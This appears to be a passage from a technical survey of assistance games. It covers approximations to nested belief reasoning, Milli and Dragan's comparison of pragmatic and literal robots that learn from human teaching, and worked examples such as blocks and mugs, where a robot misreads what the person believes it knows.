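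Hoang and Low's *nested MDP* reduces the computation needed for deeper nesting by assuming that every agent sees the whole state of the world. At level 0, an agent assumes that the other acts at random. At level k, it assumes that the other reasons at some lower level, with a probability for each. Because no agent is uncertain about the state, an agent's policy at each level is a single table with one entry per state, which the planner can reuse wherever that level appears. A level-3 agent needs only six such tables. The running time is proportional to k · h · |S|², where h is the number of steps ahead, so it grows linearly with k.

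*I-POMDP Lite* combines an ordinary POMDP with a simplified model of the other agent. The robot is uncertain about the world, but it models the other agent as someone who sees everything and thinks that the robot does too. For the lowest level of reasoning, this model has been proved nearly right when sensors and actions are nearly perfect. In experiments, I-POMDP Lite also planned faster and more robustly than an earlier approximation, which could look only a few steps ahead even in small test problems.

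Hoang and Low designed the method for self-interested agents, such as cars negotiating a junction, and it fits value alignment badly. If the designer makes the person's objective part of the state, the modelled person believes the robot can already see what she wants, so she has no reason to teach it. Better cameras don't solve this, because no sensor shows the robot her objective.

A third simplification, which in principle loses nothing, is to merge models of the person that always lead to the same behaviour, since the robot needs them only to predict what she will do. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz used this idea, called *behavioural equivalence*, in 2006 to solve I-POMDPs exactly. In the tiger game, an agent gains 10 for opening the door with the prize, loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger and loses 1 for listening. With one turn left, it should open a door only if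 it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Its infinitely many possible beliefs therefore lead to only three behaviours: open left, open right and listen.

The blocks work similarly. If a perfectly rational person gets 0.5 by placing the next block herself, she leaves it to the arm whenever she gives the arm more than a 50% chance of getting it right. For this choice, the robot needs only two models of her, however finely it divides her possible estimates. But it can merge two models exactly only if they match for the rest of the task, and two people who act alike now may react differently to the arm's next move. Under the Boltzmann rule, the robot can only merge models approximately, because someone who gives the arm a 70% chance leaves the block to it slightly less often than someone who gives it 80%.

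### Sampling

The robot can keep a random sample of the possibilities instead of giving a probability to every one. In an ordinary *particle filter*, each member of the sample, called a particle, is one possible state of the world. The robot simulates the effect of its latest action on each particle, weights the particle by how well it explains what the robot then observes, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

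Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *interactive particle filter* extends particle filtering to nested beliefs. Each particle contains a state of the world and a model of the other agent, including that agent's belief, which is itself a set of particles. To move a particle forward, the robot solves the other agent's model to predict its action, samples what that agent might observe, and runs the same filter one level down to update that agent's belief.

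The number of particles still grows exponentially with depth, because each particle contains a full set for the level below. With 100 particles per set, one level of nesting takes 10,000 particles and two levels take a million. As particles are added, the error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but a larger space usually takes more particles to reach the same error. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove error bounds only for beliefs nested one level deep.

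A small sample can also lose possibilities that matter later. In the example of the arm's half-finished reach, the robot ended with a probability of only 0.05 that she wanted the row and had not noticed the reach. If it stored its belief as twenty particles, there would be about a one in three chance that none represented this case. If she then said she had been reading a message, the robot's new probability for the tower would rest on about four particles.

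The filter does little about the curse of history, so Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also sample the observations used when the robot looks ahead, which leaves out unlikely futures. This cuts computation substantially, but the robot has no plan ready for a rare reaction. Point-based methods for I-POMDPs have a similar weakness. They cover only the beliefs that the other agent could reach from a list of starting beliefs, and Hoang and Low point out that the list may not include the true starting belief.

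Tree search simulates many complete games from the current position, keeps an average score for each action, and simulates promising actions more often. Malik and colleagues also keep a running estimate of how good each of the person's moves is under each objective, and use these estimates to choose her simulated moves. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the right values. A nested search uses a separate search to predict the other player's moves, so it has to divide its simulations among the levels.

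### Tracking beliefs without a full plan

A robot can also keep the nested beliefs and simplify the planning. In the update after the arm's reach, for example, the robot used a table with four rows and never looked ahead. With three objectives and 66 possible estimates, the table would have 198 rows, and the robot could update it after every move.

The robot still has to choose an action from these beliefs. One fast rule is to calculate how good each action would be if the robot were about to learn the objective, then average over the objectives. This requires solving only one fully informed problem per objective. But under this rule, the robot acts as if it will learn the objective on the next turn whatever it does, so it never has a reason to spend time or effort asking a question or making a move that draws out information. It can still interpret the person's teaching correctly when the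 person offers it.

To make the update, the robot also has to predict what she would do under each row of the table. If she plans many steps ahead, it has to solve her planning problem 198 times, so in practice it has to assume that she plans only a few steps ahead.

### Learned shortcuts

Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, do most of this computation in advance. They train a neural network on simulated interactions to predict which hypotheses are likely. Researchers call this *amortised* inference because the computation used in training is spread over every later use. The program then checks only the predicted hypotheses against the full nested model and weights them by how well they explain what happened.

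In the first test, a simulated agent called Alice wants to put two particular blocks out of ten next to each other. Another agent, Bob, either helps or hinders her, but has to work out which two she wants. An observer watches both and has to infer whether Bob is helping or hindering, which means working out what Bob thinks Alice wants. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, which makes 90 hypotheses. With six samples, the method was about as accurate as a program that checked all 90. In a second test, with cars at a junction, nine samples did about as well as 72.

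The network alone identified Alice's goal only about 17% of the time, but that was enough because the full model corrected its mistakes. Replacing the network's guesses with random ones gave much worse results. A network that predicted the answer directly, without a nested model, also did much worse and never correctly predicted that a driver would honk to warn another.

The method depends on simulated behaviour, which Jha and colleagues generated with their own planners for both training and testing, so the results don't show how well it would work on people. The weighting can't recover the right hypothesis if it is never among the guesses. Jha and colleagues tested only two levels of nesting, and the program observed the agents without having to act.

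Language models might learn nested reasoning without an explicit model of beliefs. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained small models only on first-order questions about where a character thinks an object is. They then tested the models on second- and third-order questions. A second-order question asks where one character thinks another thinks the object is. Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%. The models scored between 56% and 79% on second-order questions and between 46% and 69% on third-order ones, depending on how complicated the story was. The largest drop came between the first and second orders, the step a second-order model has to make. Some correct answers may come from a shortcut, since a model that ignored one of the two characters would still be right whenever both believed the same thing.

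Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MindPower*, trained a model to infer a person's beliefs from video and text, then use them to choose its own decisions and actions. The 590 scenes, set in simulated homes, include people who look for an object in the wrong place. The trained model beat GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, by about 12 percentage points on both decisions and actions, although GPT-4o scored under 3% on actions. The paper calls the robot's belief about the person's belief "second-order", but the person's belief is about the scene, such as where the milk is. The model doesn't represent what the person thinks the robot believes, so this training doesn't address how to interpret someone who is teaching the robot.

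### The largest assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant can't list a probability for every possible house because there are far too many. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network that outputs which action to take, how well the game is likely to go, what the goal looks like and what the person will do next. The goal output gives a probability for each of ten block types in each of 1,100 cells, which takes only 11,000 numbers. A tree search uses the network's predictions to look ahead, and its results train the network.

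Separating prediction from action made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants with proximal policy optimization, a standard method that has to learn both from the reward alone. The best of these assistants built about 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the number of times the simulated person placed or removed a block from 200 to 158. Once trained, AssistanceZero did as well without the tree search as with it, so this computationally heavy step was needed only during training.

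The assistant has a learned belief about the objective but no model of what the person thinks that belief is. In the formal definition of the game, the person's choices depend only on the state of the world and her goal. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But the policy in that 2016 result can also depend on the robot's belief, which a person needs to know to teach the robot. The human model that Laidlaw and colleagues trained can respond to earlier moves, so it may still show some teaching habits, but the assistant cannot represent the reason for them.

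The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have guarantees that AssistanceZero lacks, and they don't represent nested beliefs either. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The assistant keeps a separate learning program for each move the person can make and updates it with the reward that follows. The objective can change from round to round, so there is no lasting belief to track. The person's algorithm has the harder task of repeatedly calculating a good pair of policies for both players. She plays her half while the assistant adapts. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which a household robot usually doesn't.

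Lazarski and Fernández Fisac model the human's reasoning about the robot, but only for problems that one move can settle, and they assume a shared prior. None of the three methods allows more than one possibility for what the human thinks the robot believes.

AssistanceZero could take a step in that direction without the 830 billion possibilities. During training, the simulated builder could receive the assistant's prediction of the house as an extra input and choose her next block to correct the assistant's mistakes. The assistant would then learn to interpret the actions of a builder who is teaching it. However, the simulated builder would always know exactly what the assistant believed, while a real builder has to guess this from what the assistant does.

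## What happens when the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot treats a person's actions as deliberate teaching, but many are not. The person may be in a hurry, or may not realise that the robot is trying to learn what she wants. If she takes the pavement only because it is nearer, the robot becomes certain that walking on the grass is forbidden.

A robot can also make the opposite mistake of interpreting a person literally when she is deliberately teaching it, and so learn too little from her. Milli and Dragan proved that treating a non-teacher as a teacher is always at least as bad as treating a teacher literally.

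### The four pairings

Let U(H, R) be the average total reward when human H works with robot R. In the numbering that Milli and Dragan use, H0 and R0 are the literal human and robot, H1 is the pedagogic human and R1 is the pragmatic robot. For any game in which both players receive the same payoff,

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one step for each sign:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so no other robot does better with her, R0 included.
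2. H1 has adapted her behaviour to R0. As long as adapting did not make things worse, she does at least as well with R0 as H0 does.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 cannot do better with her.

The proof allows the person to be irrational in any way, provided that teaching does not lower the pair's reward. It assumes much more about the robots, since each must be an exact best response to the kind of person it expects. This requires a correct model of how such a person behaves and a prior that matches how often people want each thing.

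All three inequalities also allow equality, so the proof does not show that a mismatch ever makes the outcome worse. To show that, we need a particular game, so we return to the block game and assume that shape A has a probability of 0.2, the prior is right and nobody makes mistakes. Someone who wants L and builds as if alone starts at the side half the time, while a teacher who wants L always starts on top.

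| Pairing | She wants A | She wants L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, pragmatic robot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teacher, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Non-teacher, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Non-teacher, pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The middle two rows are equal because the literal robot completes L whatever the person does. With the pragmatic robot, everyone who wants A gets it, whether or not they are teaching, because a person building A alone has to start at the side anyway. The mismatch hurts only people who want L but start at the side without intending it as a signal, and so end up with A.

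### How many people have to teach

A designer usually doesn't know which kind of person will use the robot. Suppose that a share p of users teach and the rest do not. With each teacher, the pragmatic robot gains G = U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0) over the literal one. With everyone else it loses C = U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1). It is the better choice if p · G is greater than (1 − p) · C, which means

p > C / (G + C)

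In the block game, G and C are both 0.4, so the pragmatic robot does better only if more than half of users teach. That threshold depends on the prior. For any prior b on A below 1/3, the gain G is 2b and the loss C is 1 − 3b, so the threshold is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). It is 14% at b = 0.3, 78% at b = 0.1, and 98% at b = 0.01. Above 1/3, the two robots make the same replies.

The threshold is therefore highest where the robot is most confident that she wants L, which is also where a literal robot is hardest to correct. A designer who has no idea what p is and wants to limit the damage in the worst case should choose the literal robot, because each robot does worst with a person who isn't teaching, and the literal robot never earns less with her.

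### What people did in the grids

Milli and Dragan tested the theory on people using the grid experiment from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), in which one group of participants had a learner to teach and the other did not. A yellow goal tile was worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles each either had no effect on the score or took away 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions, and every participant played a round with each. Of the sixty participants, 58 produced usable data, 29 in each group.

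Those who taught returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group, yet earned as many points. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to an ordinary IRL algorithm that does not account for teaching, and it recovered the true penalties better from the teachers' routes. This supports the second step of the proof, in which a teacher helps even a literal robot.

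Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a literal and a pragmatic robot, and each inferred which of the eight reward functions was true. The pragmatic robot was designed for a person who cares about the points in the grid and also gets a bonus whenever the literal robot's probability for the true reward function rises. When a program simulated this person exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate, as the theory requires. With the real teaching group, the literal robot was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The pragmatic robot did worst of all with the people who were not teaching. In this experiment, a designer would have had no reason to choose the pragmatic robot for either group.

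Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who played only for themselves, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were asked and paid to teach. People at home, whom nobody has asked to teach, may well teach less often.

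They then simulated a teaching group in which people followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. A second simulation let each person switch between the two models from step to step. An even mixture fitted the group best, and when everyone used that mixture, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had their own mixture, estimated from one real participant, accuracy was again 90%. These estimates tended to lie towards one model or the other, so the differences between people reduced accuracy more than giving everyone the same even mixture did.

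Each model fitted the data far better when mixed with just 1% of the other, which suggests that both are missing something. The most likely reason is that each model alone gives almost no probability to some moves that people made.

These simulations explain only part of the result, because even at 90% the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one. The rest must come from ways real teachers depart from both models. Ho and colleagues found one in an earlier experiment, where people showed a partner which of three corners held a reward. For one corner, their model predicted that teachers would move the same way as people who weren't teaching. Instead, the teachers took swerving routes to it about three times as often, perhaps to make it obvious that they were heading for that corner. A detour like that does little harm to a literal robot's accuracy, but a pragmatic robot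 treats every step as a well-chosen lesson and can draw a firm but wrong conclusion from it.

People are better than these robots at learning from someone who may or may not be teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed the 464 recorded routes to new participants and asked them which colours were safe. They told some participants that the person in the recording was trying to show them this. Watching a real teacher multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.5, which would raise a 70% chance of being right to 78%. Being told that the route was a lesson multiplied the odds by 1.14, which would raise the same chance to 73%.

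The statistical analysis found no evidence that the two effects depended on each other. Observers who mistook an ordinary route for a lesson were not noticeably misled, but the pragmatic robot was. People may interpret a supposed lesson more cautiously when it looks odd, or the instruction may simply have made them pay closer attention. Either way, the teacher's behaviour mattered more than the learner's interpretation of it. Milli and Dragan suggest designing robots that are easier to teach, even if that means simpler ones.

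### A better model of behaviour can give worse guesses about goals

Milli and Dragan tried to fix this by giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of teachers, the step-by-step mixture. The mixture predicted people's routes much better than the pure pedagogic model, but it did not improve the robot's guesses about the reward function.

They give a small counterexample to explain how this can happen, which we can restate with blocks. A person builds three towers and six rows. Her first move is to put a block on top, put a block at the side, or fetch another block, which fits either goal. For the towers she goes on top twice and fetches once. For the rows she goes to the side four times and fetches twice. Two models try to describe her:

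| | Tower: top | Tower: fetch | Row: fetch | Row: side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches her behaviour exactly. It gives her nine moves a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times as much as model 2 does. Now let a robot use each model to infer her goals, starting from equal probabilities for tower and row. Both models identify the goal whenever she places a block, so only the three fetches matter. Under model 1, a fetch leaves the robot at one half, and the chance it gives to the right answer all three times is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under model 2, a fetch points to the row with probability 2/3. The robot gives the right answers a chance of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148, so the worse predictor infers better. (The paper prints 2/3 cubed where it should be squared, but with the correct figure the claim holds.)

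The example also depends on the robot starting with equal probabilities for the row and the tower, although this person builds twice as many rows as towers. Model 2's mistake happens to compensate for this error. If the robot starts with the correct probability of 1/3 for the tower, model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128.

That can't explain the grid results, because every participant played each reward function once, so the robots' equal starting probabilities were correct. A more likely cause is that a model can get much better at predicting moves unrelated to the goal, such as which of two white tiles a participant crosses first, and still misjudge the few moves that reveal the goal.

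Work on other kinds of human error gives some idea of how much a wrong model of the person matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in simulations of people with several known biases, wrongly assuming that a person follows the Boltzmann rule damaged the robot's inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a more distant one, and the robot concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable.

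*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper never had a fair chance to judge the cheaper package, a robot that assumes she did will infer that she likes flashy packaging. Some of these errors turned out to be much less harmful than others, so a designer who can't get the model right can at least favour the less harmful ones. The advice to choose the literal robot follows the same reasoning.

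Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, confirm that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Better models of teachers should then eventually lead to more accurate reward inference, even if the step from the pedagogic model to the mixture did not.

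### How deeply people reason

The break-even rule needs an estimate of how many people teach, and the grid experiment's only estimate comes from people who were instructed to teach. Economists have studied how deeply people reason about each other in games. Albrecht and Stone report a well-known estimate by Camerer and colleagues, who fitted a model to a large collection of human play and found an average depth of 1.5 levels. In that model, a person at level 0 does not think about the other players, and a person at any higher level assumes the others are at levels below hers. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so an average of 1.5 puts 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 44% at level 2 or above.

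The share of people who would teach depends on how we count levels. A teacher expects the robot to have a model of her, so strictly she needs two levels, one for the robot and one for its model of her. By that count, 44% of people would teach. But she may think of the robot's learning as a plain fact about a machine, the way people know that a thermostat reacts to a draught. Then one level is enough, and 78% would teach. In the block game, where the threshold is one half, the first figure favours the literal robot and the second favours the pragmatic one.

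It's a stretch to apply either figure to a kitchen, because the estimate comes from strategic games, and people working on something else have less reason to think about a partner's reasoning. The same caution applies to newer evidence that people can reason at greater depth. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 67 people play 150 rounds as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The participants believed the employer was a person, but it was a program that adapted to them.

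The researchers compared several accounts of how the participants chose. In the one that fitted best, people predict the employer from its past choices and also allow for how their own choice will affect what it does next. This second-order reasoning is close to what a teacher does. But an employee who wants to shirk unnoticed gains by being hard to predict, whereas a teacher wants the robot to understand her, so people who can reason this way when shirking won't necessarily do so when teaching.

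Much deeper recursion may also help little. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in which artificial agents played repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiated with each other. Reasoning deeper than level 2 brought the agents no significant benefit.

### The objection to modelling minds at all

So far the dispute has been about which model of the person's mind a robot should have, but Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that inferring hidden mental states is the wrong foundation for most social interaction. He says the usual approach assumes that meaning travels from a hidden inner state to outward behaviour, that an observer has to work back from the behaviour to the state, and that the behaviour and its context contain everything the observer needs.

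Drawing on sociologists who study conversation in detail, Jung replies that people mostly settle the meaning of an action together, through how they respond to it. For example, a raised hand becomes a greeting when someone waves back. He wants robots to learn how to enter, sustain and repair an interaction, and to treat each of their own actions as a proposal that the person can accept or turn down. He claims that theory of mind covers only some situations, and that robots built on it will reach a plateau.

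The criticism of the third assumption is fair for a robot that runs IRL on recorded behaviour. It applies less well to an assistance game, in which the robot also acts and can choose an action partly for what the person's reaction will reveal. His point about repair is harder to answer. In the example of the red and blue buttons, the robot could not discover that it and the person were using opposite codes. A robot designed around repair would treat a returned object as evidence of a misunderstanding and change its interpretation of the button.

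Still, the arm can't infer from coordination alone whether she wants A or L. She knows which shape she wants before she touches a block, and two people who wanted different shapes could coordinate equally smoothly up to the last move. Jung's case is stronger when the person hasn't made up her mind, a situation the assistance game excludes by treating her objective as fixed from the start. His paper presents an argument but no experiment comparing the two kinds of robot.

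### What she can get and what she does get

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot against Milli and Dragan's result on different grounds. They argue that, "regardless of modeling accuracy", a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, which gives her more control over the outcome. The block game supports this, because at a prior of 0.2 only the pragmatic robot lets her get either shape, provided she knows which block to play.

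Milli and Dragan measure what people get on average, including those who don't know which block to play. The two measures can give opposite results, as they do in the block game. But the average covers a single attempt. With the pragmatic robot, someone who wants L, starts at the side and ends up with A can start on top next time and get L from then on, without any theory about the robot's beliefs. Someone who wants A from the literal robot has no such fix and will fail every time. Over many attempts this favours the pragmatic robot, provided that people learn from the first failure and don't stop using the robot.

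Control also protects the person when the robot's prior is wrong, a case the ranking excludes by assuming the prior is correct. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.2, but people in this house want A half the time. The literal robot always completes L, so it averages 1. The pragmatic robot averages 1.5 when nobody teaches, because everyone who wants A gets it and so do half of those who want L. If people want A with frequency f, the share who must teach for the pragmatic robot to do better than the literal one, given this prior, is (1 − 3f)/(1 − f). Once f passes 1/3, the pragmatic robot does better even if nobody teaches.

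Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer no theorem about people who are not teaching. This result depends on a feature of the block game, where a block at the side is the right reply both to a person who wants A and to a teacher who wants L. In a game without such a safe reply, a pragmatic robot that misinterprets an idle move could do damage that later moves cannot repair.

### Estimating whether she teaches

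A robot can keep a joint probability over what a person wants and whether she is teaching, and update it with each move. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 that she wants A and 0.7 that she is teaching, the share of teachers that Milli and Dragan found in the teaching group.

She puts her block at the side. A teacher who wanted L would not have done that, and a non-teacher who wanted L would have done it half the time. The remaining possibilities are a teacher who wants A (0.14), a non-teacher who wants A (0.06) and a non-teacher who wants L (0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12). The two A cases make up 0.20 of the 0.32 total, so A has a probability of 0.625, and the robot answers with a side block and completes A. The probability of A exceeds one half only when the prior probability that she teaches is above one half, the same threshold as before.

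The same move has also lowered the probability that she is a teacher from 0.7 to 0.44, because most teachers want L and would have started on top. If she wants A again for the next shape and starts at the side again, the robot now assigns A a probability of only 0.47 and completes L, although it completed A the first time. The robot can avoid this if it finds out afterwards that A was right, for example because she leaves the finished shape standing. Teachers and non-teachers who want A both start at the side, so once the robot knows that she wanted A, the probability that she is a teacher returns to 0.7. To learn what kind of person it works with, a robot needs to know how earlier tasks turned out.

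*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) applies the idea to machines that a person and a robot steer together. Before the task, the method computes a set of candidate models of the person. In the first, the person ignores the robot, and in each later one, the person has adapted to a robot that expects the person described by the previous model. During the task, the robot compares the machine's actual motion with the motion each model predicts, giving recent evidence more weight. It then chooses its action using the probability distribution over all the models.

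In simulation, the method performed better than acting on the single most likely candidate or averaging ready-made responses to all the candidates. However, the simulated people and the robot shared a known goal, so the robot only had to learn how each person reasoned. The method also can't recognise behaviour outside its set of candidates.

That limit may be why better modelling did not help in the grids. A mixture of a literal and a pedagogic model covers everyone in between, but not someone whose behaviour falls outside that range. The problem is smaller in games with simple rules, such as rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent's goal is already known. Sohail and colleagues also had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model from 2025, play rock-paper-scissors against programs of three reasoning depths. It adjusted its own depth to each opponent and did better than human players.

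### Recent trials with people

Two trials from 2026 paired people with agents that model their partner. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a cooking game in which a pair has to settle on one of three recipes without talking. The researchers first trained simulated partners to adapt to whoever they play with, then trained their agent with those partners, which is a learned version of level-2 reasoning. Twenty-five people played with this agent and with PACE, an agent trained only with partners that never adapt. The pairs delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE. People also rated the new agent as more adaptive, and its results improved from one episode to the next while PACE's stayed flat.

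Simulations in the same study show how much a robot can lose by ignoring a partner's adaptation. The existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with partners who never adapted, and between 35% and 56% with ones who did. When Biswas and colleagues retrained those methods against adaptive partners, all of them improved. In the break-even rule, this means the gain G was large. Neither player had a private goal in this game, because any of the three recipes would do as long as both chose the same one. The study is good evidence for modelling how a partner responds to the robot, but it doesn't show whether such a model helps a robot infer what the person wants.

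*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) involves goals that the robot can't see. In its pilot, five people worked with a robot whose planner is a language model, once with a module that infers the partner's goal and once without it. They took an average of 5.2 steps with the module and 6.4 without. Four of the five became so frustrated with another robot, trained by reinforcement learning, that they gave up, so it would be unwise to count on people patiently learning a robot's habits. Five people are too few to establish a difference of about one step. The module also doesn't model what the partner thinks the robot knows.

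Neither trial set a literal robot against a pragmatic one, as Malik and colleagues did in their pilot with twelve people.

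## When the person is wrong about what the robot believes

Someone trying to teach a robot can mislead it if she misjudges what it already believes. Fisac and colleagues' equations largely exclude this, because they assume she knows the robot's belief b_R and treat any error as noise in her choices. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) acknowledges a similar simplification in its earlier models, which treated the person as knowing all she needed to know about the robot. But *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) points out that people who teach robots usually can't see what the robot has learned.

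### A silence that the robot misreads

A person and a household robot are putting away mugs, and only the person knows whether the mugs belong on the shelf or in the cupboard. The robot's previous owners nearly all used the cupboard, so it starts with a probability of 0.05 for the shelf. The person puts the first mug on the shelf while the robot watches. If people put a mug in the right place nine times out of ten, Bayes' rule raises the shelf's probability to (0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

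She knows nothing about the previous owners, so she assumes the robot started with no opinion, in which case one mug would have moved its belief from 0.5 to 0.9. That seems clear enough to her, so she sits down and leaves the next mug to the robot.

As when she could place a block herself or leave it to the arm, the reward is 1 for the right place and 0 for the wrong one, minus 0.5 if she places the object herself. She expects the robot to use whichever place it thinks more likely, and β is again 5. She therefore leaves the mug to the robot with probability 0.924 if she expects it to choose the right place, and 0.076 if she expects it to choose the wrong one.

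A pragmatic robot that assumes she knows its belief reasons that she can see it is about to use the cupboard, and that she would probably have stepped in if she wanted the shelf. It multiplies the shelf's probability, 0.32, by 0.076 and the cupboard's, 0.68, by 0.924. After normalizing, the shelf's probability falls to 0.037, which is lower than the 0.05 it had before she taught the robot anything.

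If she keeps her back turned, the pragmatic robot counts the same evidence again for each mug she leaves to it. After five mugs, its probability for the shelf is below two in a million. Suppose she then turns round and puts the next mug on the shelf herself. This raises the pragmatic robot's probability for the shelf to only 0.0002, and she has to put three mugs there before it exceeds one half. A literal robot would also have put the first five mugs in the cupboard, but it would have drawn no conclusion from her sitting down, so her one mug would raise its probability for the shelf from 0.32 to 0.81.

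The same kind of reasoning helped the pragmatic robot in ChefWorld, where it correctly inferred from the person's inaction that she wanted soup. The simulated person there always knew what the robot believed.

A robot with an accurate second-order model would know that she thinks it expects the shelf. If she had wanted the cupboard, and had put the first mug on the shelf by mistake, she would probably have stepped in to stop it. Her silence is then evidence for the shelf:

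| What the robot assumes she expects it to do | Probability of the shelf after she leaves the mug |
|---|---|
| Use the cupboard | 0.04 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.32 |
| Use the shelf | 0.85 |

The robot puts the mug on the shelf only if it is at least 71% sure that this is what she expects.

Some evidence suggests that people's feedback depends on what they think a learner has already learned. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) cites earlier evidence that it depends on how the agent currently behaves, and recommends that trainers praise a good action less and less as the agent adopts it. An agent that interpreted missing praise as disapproval would then unlearn the action just as it got it right.

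Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, model the same problem for people who teach a robot arm by moving it with their hands. The teacher estimates what the robot can do from the attempts she has watched and her prior ideas about robots. If she stops when she thinks she has shown enough, but the robot still fails in some situations, she has overestimated it. If she keeps repeating nearly identical demonstrations, she has underestimated how much each one taught it.

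In one experiment, thirty people with no background in robotics taught a small arm to travel through a maze from anywhere in a starting zone. Across this and a second experiment, feedback and guidance raised teaching efficiency, the share of the task learned per demonstration, by about 169% to 180%. This suggests that unaided teachers often misjudge the robot, although some of the guidance also told people directly how to teach.

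### Inferring her estimate from her actions

A robot could calculate the human's estimate by starting from what she probably believed at first and updating it with everything she has seen the robot do. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, call this approach open-loop because it never uses her own actions to check the result. The approach depends on a correct starting point. If the robot with the mugs assumed she shared its prior, it would calculate her estimate as 0.32 when it was really 0.9.

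Her actions provide a check, but they depend on both her objective and her estimate. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to expect the shelf or the cupboard. When she leaves the mug, it becomes 92% sure that she expects it to choose the right place, but it still thinks there is a 32% chance that the right place is the shelf. It has learned that she is happy with what she thinks it will do, but not what she thinks it will do. If she later mentions that the mugs go on the shelf, the robot can conclude that she probably thought it already knew.

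Brooks and Szafir tested the easier case, where the program is given the person's goal and has to infer her model of the robot. They recruited 102 people online to move a marker across a grid to one of three squares in the top row, passing a virtual robot near the middle. Each person took turns with the robot, and a collision restarted the trial. The robot followed one of four rules: it stayed still, moved at random, headed for the square where the person started, or chased the person.

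Before each set of five trials, participants read which rule the robot would follow and played a practice round. They could start the trials only after correctly predicting the robot's next move. The researchers therefore knew what each person believed about the robot and could check the program's answers.

For each rule, the program calculated how good every move would be for someone who expected the robot to follow that rule. It used the Boltzmann rule to turn these values into probabilities, then Bayes' rule to combine the evidence from all her moves, treating the robot's four possible rules as equally likely at the start. The researchers used ten participants' data to set the reward for reaching the goal and the penalty for each step, and tested the program on the other 92.

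The program identified the right rule from a single trial 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and had it among its top two choices 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It mostly confused the robot that stayed still with the one heading for a fixed square, and the random robot with the chasing one. People can safely pass close to a robot that stays still or follows a predictable path, but they have reason to keep away from the other two. Their moves therefore showed more clearly whether they thought the robot was safe to pass than which rule they expected it to follow.

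People may not form much more detailed models than that. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, propose that a driver predicts a self-driving car's movements by recognising a broad pattern, such as merging or staying in its lane. Their neural network compresses the recent movements of both cars into one of a few codes, for example eight, then uses the code and the current positions to estimate what the person expects the robot to do next. In an initial user study, its estimates were closer to people's own predictions than those of existing methods. If this holds more generally, a robot might need to track only a few possible estimates instead of a fine grid of probabilities.

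Brooks and Szafir also tested whether modelling a person's view of the robot helps to infer her goal. One version of their program inferred the goal and the rule together, while the other assumed that the person treated the robot as a fixed obstacle. The two performed about equally well, and both nearly always identified the right goal with high confidence by the time the person approached it. The direction in which someone walks is strong evidence of where she is going, so this task left little room for improvement. In the mug example, by contrast, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the person's estimate.

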